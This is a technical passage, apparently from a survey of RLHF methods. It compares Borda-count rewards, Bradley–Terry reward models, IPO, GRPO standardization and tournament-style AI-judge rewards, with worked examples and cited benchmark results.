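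In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace the exponential loss to the mismatch between the responses people compare and those the starting model writes. They study reward models whose rewards are clipped to a limited range. When both sets of responses come from the same distribution, distortion grows only in proportion to η, as in Nash learning, though possibly with a larger constant. Developers therefore have good reason to collect comparisons of responses from the model they are about to train.

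All these bounds describe worst cases, and typical losses may be much smaller. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured distortion using people's ratings of four coffees. They trained on one simulated comparison per person and measured utility with held-out ratings. For the worst-off group, Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28, a loss of about 22%. Their method, which can choose different coffees for different groups, reduced this to 1.08. It requires knowing which groups each person belongs to, and it helps most when a group's members share a favorite.

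The theory assumes that raters' mistakes reveal how strongly they care, which is one of its weaker points. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, point out that developers can rarely check this assumption. They prove that if raters make no mistakes, any method that uses only comparisons can fall short of the best achievable result by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies the model can choose from.

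When the "voters" are prompts instead of people, the loss arises even if all raters agree. A model can't always predict which strategy suits a prompt. Suppose that checking its work makes its answers slightly tedious on most problems but prevents a serious error on a few. Raters would usually prefer the direct answer, and their comparisons would not measure how much checking helped on those few problems.

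Zhao and colleagues tested this on 50 math and reasoning questions. For each question, they found two correct answers, only one of which backtracked to reconsider earlier steps. Gemini 2.0 Pro, acting as the rater, preferred the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases. The test used an AI rater and only pairs in which both answers were correct, so it shows the small penalty for backtracking but not how much backtracking helps.

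### Feedback that shows strength

The most direct remedy is to ask raters how good each response is. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model fitted to utilities by least squares learns each response's average utility, because the average minimizes squared error. A developer who has full rankings may need to add only a few ratings. Zhao and colleagues cite a result that this keeps distortion below a constant, however many options there are. The number of ratings required grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of options.

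These results assume that ratings measure utility accurately. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often make up an answer on the spot. In two datasets used for RLHF, removing the least consistent raters shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. It also changed the majority's verdict on whether a response was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. A developer who uses ratings therefore needs to check whether raters give similar ratings when asked again.

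A developer could also collect two comparisons from each rater and record that they came from the same person. Suppose half the raters value one response 2 points above another, and half value it 2 points below. If each rater compares the pair twice, 39.5% choose the first response both times, compared with 25% if they were all indifferent. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per rater can be enough to work out the full mix of rater types, under some assumptions about the structure of preferences. The developer could then pursue goals other than the highest average. For example, a response worth 2 to everyone has the same average as one worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the rest, but someone who cares about equality would choose the first.

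Shirali and colleagues use linked comparisons to correct DPO. The two comparisons can involve different prompts, as long as the same person judged both. From these pairs, a model learns how much raters' utility gaps vary, and the corrected method predicts the chance of winning as

$$P \approx \sigma(\Delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\Delta)\,V$$

where Δ is the average utility gap between two responses, *V* is the variance of that gap across raters, and σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function. Disagreement pulls the predicted win rate toward 50%. With an average gap of 1 and a variance of 1, the prediction falls from 73% to 69%. Ordinary DPO would read a 69% win rate as a gap of only 0.78, while the corrected version recovers the gap of 1. The correction is only approximate, and it is zero when Δ is zero, so it can't show which side of an even split cares more.

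In a small simulation with three types of rater, ordinary DPO favored compromise responses, although average utility was highest for responses near the favorites of two of the types. The corrected version favored these higher-utility responses, and did so more clearly when the researchers made the correction stronger than the theory suggests.

Shirali and colleagues have an exact method for cases where a developer can get a judgment from every type of rater on each pair. It trains only on pairs where all types agree. This works because the odds of independent choices multiply, so among unanimous results, the log odds for one response are the sum of the types' utility gaps. In the example with summaries, the three types agree on a short or medium summary only 9% of the time, but when they do, they choose the short one 73% of the time. The unanimous choices show that short summaries have the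 higher average utility, although medium ones win slightly more individual votes.

However, the method discards the other 91% of the data. Shirali and colleagues prove that when there are more than three types of rater, a loss that trains the language model directly can reliably find the best result only if it discards every pair on which the types disagree. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging their rewards uses all the data but takes more computation.

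The researchers tested the unanimity method on Llama 3 8B, with simulated raters who preferred long, short or medium-length text. It raised a reward model's agreement with average utility from 89.6% to 93.9%, and DPO's from 67.4% to 71.7%. To get enough labels, they repeated the simulated votes on each pair until all three types agreed. This would be expensive with real raters, and if each rater always made the same choice on a given pair, types with different preferences on that pair would never agree.

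Halpern and colleagues describe two other sources of information. A rater who picks the best of three responses has in effect made two linked comparisons, and under some assumptions such picks reveal almost everything about the mix of preferences. A developer must fit a model that allows for different types of rater to benefit from this, because a single reward fitted to such picks can rank a minority's choice first. The time a rater takes can also help, since people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. But long or difficult responses also take more time to judge, so a developer would have to distinguish delays caused by indifference from those caused by the responses themselves.

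## Using the points directly as the training reward

A developer could skip the fitted reward model and train the language model directly on the Borda scores, which are 0.7 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.2 for C. The order would be the same, because a fitted reward follows the Borda order when every pair is compared equally often. But the gaps between the rewards would change, and with a KL penalty those gaps affect how strongly the trained model favors one response over another.

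If training reaches its optimum, the new model gives response *y* the probability

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

In words, training multiplies each response's starting probability by an exponential of its reward, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) includes a short proof. The table applies the formula to a model that starts out giving A, B and C equally often.

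| Reward for A, B and C | β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda scores: 0.7, 0.6, 0.2 | 1 | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| Fitted rewards: 0.62, 0.31, −0.93 | 1 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| Borda totals: 7, 6, 2 | 1 | 73% | 27% | under 1% |
| Borda scores: 0.7, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.1 | 73% | 27% | under 1% |

The last two rows match because multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. Each fitted reward is about 3.1 times the amount by which the response's Borda score exceeds one half, so Borda scores with β at 0.32 would give almost the same model as fitted rewards with β at 1. This approximation holds because the logistic curve is nearly straight in the middle, and none of the three responses wins or loses nearly all its comparisons.

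### When every rater agrees

The two kinds of reward differ most when raters are unanimous. If there are only two responses and everybody prefers the first, the Bradley–Terry gap between their rewards is infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that the best model then never gives the second response, however large β is.

Small samples make unanimity common. If 80% of people prefer one response, three randomly chosen raters will all prefer it 51% of the time, and a single rater's choice always counts as unanimous. A separate reward model offers some protection because developers regularize it, which keeps it from reaching the infinite gap. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection unless the developer stops training early. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) likewise attributes DPO's over-optimization to an implicit reward that can grow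 until it outweighs the KL penalty.

Even when raters aren't unanimous, the Bradley–Terry scale stretches differences between win probabilities near 0% or 100%. Raising a response's chance of beating another from 50% to 60% adds about 0.4 to the gap between their rewards, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.3%.

A Borda score lies between 0 and 1. Suppose raters always prefer one of two responses, and a response's comparison with itself counts as half a win. The preferred response then scores 0.75 and the other scores 0.25. If β is the weight on the KL penalty, a model that starts out giving the two equally often ends up giving the preferred one 62% of the time when β is 1, and 99% when β is 0.1.

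The bound is useful only if β suits the reward scale. With rewards between 0 and 1, training can change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, which OpenAI chose for rewards on a different scale, the bound would be too high to matter in practice.

### Identity preference optimization

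*Identity preference optimization* (IPO), which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues introduced, trains a language model on average win rates without calculating them first. Their general objective applies a function to the chance that one response beats another, averages the result over opponents, and subtracts a KL penalty. If the function is the log odds and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the objective has the same solution as ordinary RLHF and DPO. IPO uses the identity function, which leaves the chance unchanged, so its reward is the average win rate, or Borda score.

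The score still depends on which opponents a response is compared with. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes them as coming from any fixed model, while *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) takes them from the starting model. When the opponents come from the starting model, B has a higher reward than A if that model writes C less than 20% of the time.

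Like DPO, IPO learns from recorded pairs. Let $h(y) = \log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ measure how much more likely a response has become. The loss on a pair is

$$\text{loss} = \left(h(\text{preferred}) - h(\text{rejected}) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

Each judgment pulls the gap toward a fixed target, 1/(2β) in favor of the preferred response. When raters disagree, the pulls partly cancel. If raters judge every pair of *m* responses *n* times, setting the slope of the total loss to zero gives

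$$h(i) = \frac{\text{wins}_i - \text{losses}_i}{2\beta\, m\, n} + \text{constant}$$

Across the five raters, wins minus losses are 4 for A, 2 for B and −6 for C. These are the centered Borda scores, so IPO with balanced comparisons amounts to training on Borda points, which have equal steps between ranks. If β is 0.1 and the three responses start equally likely, the trained model gives A 65% of the time, B 33% and C 2%.

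Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues compared IPO with DPO in small simulations. One used three responses with a single judgment on each pair, as one rater's ranking would provide. DPO ended up always choosing the top response, whatever the value of β. IPO stayed closer to the starting model when β was larger. By the formula above, IPO should give the three responses 45%, 32% and 23% of the time when β is 1.

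In another simulation, the first of four responses beats the second 99% of the time but loses to each of the others 75% of the time. The fourth beats every other response 75% of the time. With β at 0.1, IPO favored the fourth response and DPO favored the first. The researchers attribute this difference to the lopsided 99% result, but that can't be the whole explanation. The fourth response has a Borda score of 0.69 and the first only 0.50, so the best Bradley–Terry fit to balanced comparisons also ranks the fourth highest. DPO's preference for the first must have come from an uneven sample of comparisons or from incomplete training. IPO's real advantage in these tests is that it limits the gaps between responses, though none of the tests involved a language model.

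### Standardizing rewards within a group

Many developers now use *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that rescales the rewards itself. For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses and a judge or reward model scores them. GRPO then turns each score into an *advantage*:

$$\text{advantage}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

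Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, usually with a KL penalty. The table gives the advantages of A, B and C under three ways of counting the five raters' rankings.

| Reward | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | 0.93 | 0.46 | −1.39 |
| Copeland rule | 0 | 1.22 | −1.22 |
| First places | 0.27 | 1.07 | −1.34 |

All three rules push C down, but they divide the upward push differently. The Borda count pushes A up twice as much as B, while the Copeland rule doesn't push A up at all.

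Standardization makes the scale of the points irrelevant, so totals of 7, 6 and 2 give the same advantages as scores of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2. The fitted rewards are so close to a rescaled version of the scores that they also give the same advantages to two decimal places. For this group, a developer using GRPO would gain nothing by replacing the reward model with Borda points.

Standardization can also exaggerate small differences. In a group of two responses with different rewards, the advantages are always 1 and −1, so a vote of 3 to 2 has the same effect as a vote of 5 to 0. As C becomes rare, more groups contain only A and B. If the raters rank each new group from scratch, B gets 1 and A gets −1 in those groups. With stored Borda scores from the original three responses, these advantages would be reversed.

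### Equal steps in place of reward gaps

In *GOPO*, Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether the gaps between a reward model's scores are worth keeping. Their method ranks the responses in each group by reward, then gives the best an advantage of 2, the worst −2, and the others evenly spaced values between them. A, B and C would get 2, 0 and −2, so B would no longer be reinforced.

They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on groups of eight responses, using publicly available reward models. OpenAI's GPT-5 then compared the trained models' responses with those from ordinary GRPO after the same number of training steps, judging each pair on five criteria and taking the majority. For the largest model, the rank-based version won 52% to 61% of comparisons on summaries and 46% to 59% on chat, depending on the training step and the randomness of the sampling. The rank-based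 version also reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps.

Some of that speed may come from larger updates rather than from the equal steps. The values run from −2 to 2, so for groups of eight the average squared advantage is 1.71, compared with 1 for GRPO's standardized rewards. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the wider spread makes the gradients larger and moves the model away from its starting point faster. Comparing the two methods at equal KL divergence, or with the ranks rescaled to match GRPO, would separate the two effects.

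A strict ranking also has to separate responses that are nearly equal, and with equal steps it rewards the top one as much as if it were far better. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) avoids this by letting an AI judge group responses into tiers, after a checker removes those with wrong answers. If the judge puts one response on top, two in the middle and one at the bottom, their win rates are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, with ties counting as half-wins. Subtracting the average gives rewards of 0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5. If all the responses tie, every reward is zero.

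### Win rates and tournaments with AI judges

When one judge compares every pair of responses in a group, each response's win rate is its Borda score on that judge's ballot. Recent experiments with such rewards each use a single AI model as the judge in place of human raters, so there are no competing groups of raters to reconcile. The experiments can test whether relative judgments make a good training signal, but not whether the Borda count is a good way to settle disagreements between people.

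In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to write research reports using web search. For each question, the model wrote eight reports, and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model judged them against criteria written by GPT-4o. One method used win rates over all 28 pairs. Their own method ran several knockout tournaments with shuffled brackets and gave each report one point for every round it survived.

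A tournament like this is also a positional rule, but not the Borda count. If the judge always follows the same ranking of eight reports, one two-way knockout gives them, on average, 3, 1.43, 1, 0.69, 0.46, 0.29, 0.14 and 0 points from best to worst. The step from second place to first is more than three times as large as any other. Running more tournaments brings the reports' totals closer to these proportions, but does not make the steps equal, as they are in the Borda count.

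The table shows scores on Deep Research Bench, a test of long research reports, with the same 72-billion-parameter model as judge.

| Reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Best method that scores each report alone | 42.8 | 50.7 |
| Win rate over all pairs | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Tournaments, average of ten versions | 47.1 | 51.8 |
| Tournaments, best version | 52.3 | 55.1 |

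On average, the ten versions led win rates by only about one point. Yang and colleagues emphasize the best version, which finished 4.5 points ahead, but the average is a fairer comparison because a different version was best after each pass, and four of the ten did worse than win rates after the second pass. Tournaments have a clearer advantage in the number of judge calls, since three knockouts take 21 per group instead of 28.

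*RankBuffer* (2026) compares a wider range of methods on 1,000 prompts, again with eight responses per group. The model in training was Qwen3-8B, and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was the judge. The methods that use comparisons work as follows:

- Pairwise Rank compares all pairs, ranks the responses by win rate and spaces their rewards evenly.
- RRC-SCR also compares all pairs, and bases the rewards on the wins.
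- RRC-AGR compares each response with seven fixed reference responses.
- Tournament-GRPO runs three knockout tournaments.
- ArenaRL compares every response with the first one to seed a single knockout, and judges each match in both orders.
- RankBuffer places each response on a stored scale of earlier responses, then ranks those that land in the same interval.

| Method | Average score | Judge tokens (millions) | Judge calls |
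|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.0 | – | – |
| Best method that scores each response alone | 53.4 | 24 | 31,000 |
| RRC-AGR | 51.6 | 201 | 219,000 |
| Pairwise Rank | 56.4 | 188 | 103,000 |
| Tournament-GRPO | 56.8 | 157 | 84,000 |
| RankBuffer | 57.3 | 89 | 37,000 |
| ArenaRL | 57.5 | 155 | 101,000 |
| RRC-SCR | 57.7 | 201 | 104,000 |

The scores are averages over four benchmarks of open-ended writing and chat. Every method that compares responses within a group does 3 to 4 points better than the best method that scores each response separately. A likely reason is that a judge asked for a score from 0 to 10 often gives several responses the same number, which leaves GRPO little to learn from.

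The differences among the within-group methods are too small to choose a winner from single figures. The two that compare all pairs, and so come closest to a Borda count, finished first and last of the five. Cost separates the methods more clearly. RankBuffer used about nine judge calls per group, hardly more than scoring each response once, and less than half as many tokens as Pairwise Rank. (The token counts for RRC-SCR and RRC-AGR are identical to the last digit, although RRC-AGR made twice as many calls, so at least one is probably wrong.)

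In both studies, the judge that supplied the rewards also graded the final results, so some of the improvement may reflect the judge's biases, such as a preference for length or a certain style. The comparison by Choi and colleagues is stronger in this respect because GPT-5 was not used in the training.

### A "Borda reward" that counts matching positions

*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) uses a reward named after Borda that is not a Borda count. The researchers trained a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, to rank the possible answers to survey questions in the order that people in different countries would prefer. A separate model for each country predicted the correct ranking from survey data. In this *federated* setup, each country's data stay with that country, and only the rewards go to a central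 server.

The language model earns points for each position where its ranking matches the country's predicted ranking. With four answers, a match in first place earns 4 points, second place 3, third place 2 and fourth place 1. Dividing the total by 10 gives a reward between 0 and 1.

The weights resemble Borda points, but the results can be very different. Suppose a country's ranking is A, B, C, D. If the language model answers B, C, D, A, it puts three of the six pairs in the right order, but no item is in the right position, so its reward is 0. If it answers D, B, C, A, it puts only one pair in the right order, but the two middle items are in the right positions, so its reward is 0.5.

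The server then combines the countries' rewards by taking their average, minimum or maximum, or by giving more weight to countries the model has served poorly. With the position-matching reward, this adaptive weighting reached an average score of 0.61, compared with 0.58 for simple averaging. Simple averaging did slightly better for the worst-served country, at 0.47 compared with 0.45. No step adds up the points that each answer receives from the countries' rankings, so these results are not evidence for or against Borda points.

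### Scoring responses that nobody has ranked

IPO trains only on recorded pairs, so it doesn't require points for new responses. Reinforcement learning does, so the developer needs fresh judgments or a model that predicts the points.

A predictor brings back much of the trouble the developer hoped to avoid. Like a reward model, it can be wrong about text unlike anything the raters saw. Halpern and colleagues point out that a learned preference model must generalize from rated responses to new ones, from the prompts in the data to new prompts, and from the raters to the wider population. A model trained on Borda scores instead of pairwise choices makes predictions on a different scale but must generalize in the same ways.

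The predictor can also evaluate the whole group at once. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *GRRM*, trained a model to compare several translations, rank them and give each a score. On translations rated by people, it put pairs in the right order about as often as a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on the same data. On a harder set full of idioms and slang, it ranked a human expert's translation above a machine's 74% of the time, compared with 59% for the reward model.

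Fresh judgments are more reliable than predictions if the judge is good, but they require many comparisons. Covering every pair in 4,000 groups of eight takes 112,000. AI judges can make that many during a training run, but human raters usually can't. RankBuffer reduces the work by keeping four ranked responses to each prompt as a starting scale, then adding and removing responses as the model changes. The judge needs to read the stored responses, not just know their order. When the researchers hid the text, the score on one benchmark fell from 82.8 to 51.9.

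Random comparisons are another way to reduce the number of human judgments when the set of responses is small and fixed. *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo, 2026) uses an estimate that needs only one comparison. In a simplified form, the developer draws two of *K* responses at random, allowing the same one twice, and shows them to a rater. The first response drawn gets a score of *K* if it wins and 0 if it loses, and every other response gets 0 either way.

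For A, B and C, any single estimate is either 0 or 3, which is far from a true Borda score. But A comes up first a third of the time and wins 63% of those comparisons, counting comparisons with itself as half-wins. Its average estimate is therefore 1/3 × 0.63 × 3 = 0.63, which is its Borda score under the same counting. The same comparisons also give correct averages for B and C.

Random comparisons keep showing people poor responses. Tsuchiya and colleagues study systems that learn while serving users, measuring the total loss from not always showing the best response. In the worst case, even the best method's loss grows with the two-thirds power of the number of rounds, so eight times as many rounds mean four times the loss. Their results cover small, fixed sets of options, not the practically unlimited responses of a language model.

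### Relative scores cannot show overall progress

The Borda points in a strict ranking of eight responses always add up to 28, so the average stays at 3.5 even if all eight responses improve or all get worse. A developer who plots the average reward during training will therefore see a flat line. For this reason, Yang and colleagues used the reward curve for their tournament rewards only to check that the calculation was working, and measured progress on a separate benchmark.

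Relative scores also reward the best response in a bad group. If all eight answers to a medical question are dangerous, the least dangerous one gets the top score. Ordinary GRPO also reinforces that answer when the reward is absolute, because it subtracts the group's average. But with an absolute reward, the developer can see that every score is low and discard the group or flag the problem.

Fixed reference responses restore some of this information, since a developer can track how often new responses beat them. They work less well as the only source of reward. RRC-AGR, which relies on seven of them per prompt, had the lowest score of the comparison-based methods in the *RankBuffer* tests, possibly because once the model can beat all seven, its responses tie for the highest reward, leaving no differences in reward for GRPO to use.

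RankBuffer's scale can grow instead. By the last of four passes through the data, 82% of the stored responses in the top tenth of the scale had ranked above everything already stored when the judge placed them. This is evidence that the model kept improving by the judge's standards. The rewards didn't reflect the improvement, because RankBuffer still converts each group's order into the same eight evenly spaced values.
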